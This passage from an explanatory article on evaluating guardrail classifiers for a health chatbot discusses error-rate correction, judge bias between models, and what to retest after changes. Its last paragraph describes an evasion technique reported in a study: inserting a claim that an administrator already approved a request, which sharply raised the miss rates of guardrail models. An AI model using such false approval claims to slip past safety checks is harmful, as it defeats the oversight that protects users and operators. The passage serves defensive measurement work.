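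A company watching only the false-alarm rate would hardly have noticed the difference. The Rogan–Gladen correction would also give it the wrong answer. If 20% of actions in traffic like AgentDojo's were violations, Llama Guard would flag 18.8%. Correcting that with the rates from the first set gives an estimate of 13%.

### What to retest after a change

A new version of the chatbot can cause the same problem, even if the policy and classifier don't change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points worse with one judge and 22 points worse with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The shared error rates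 were wrong because the judges were much better at recognising mistakes in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately on each model's answers before using the same error rates for all models. That may not be enough when two models are nearly equal. On maths questions, the judges were not clearly better at grading one model's answers than the other's, yet correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two models were almost tied.

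For the health chatbot, different changes require different tests.

| Change | What to retest | What the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of one rule | That check, its threshold and the verdict, plus every other check in the same prompt | Gold labels for the other rules |
| The combination logic | The code, the thresholds and the verdict | All gold answers to the rules |
| The classifier | Every check and threshold | All gold labels, if the new classifier judges the same replies |
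| The chatbot's model or instructions | The violation rate, recall and false-alarm rate, on new replies | The rules and the old labels, as a test of the classifier on old replies |
| The users | The base rate, precision and thresholds, plus recall and the false-alarm rate if the topics or languages are new | Recall and the false-alarm rate, if only the number of violations has changed |

When the company adds a rule, it needs to test the combined verdict as well as the new rule's own, because the new rule's false alarms add to those of the other rules. When it releases a new version of the chatbot, it also needs to label responses from that version, which may break the policy in different words. If the old version told users to "stop taking" their tablets and the new one suggests "a short break", a classifier that learned the first phrase could miss the second. The flagged rate would then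 fall, and the company might think the chatbot had improved.

Users who want to get past the guardrail will also change what they write. Ray edited each of the 35 AgentDojo violations to include a short claim that an administrator had already approved the request. Miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested, with one model's rising from 11% to 71%. A company that measured recall before users discovered such a phrase would need to measure it again with the phrase included.
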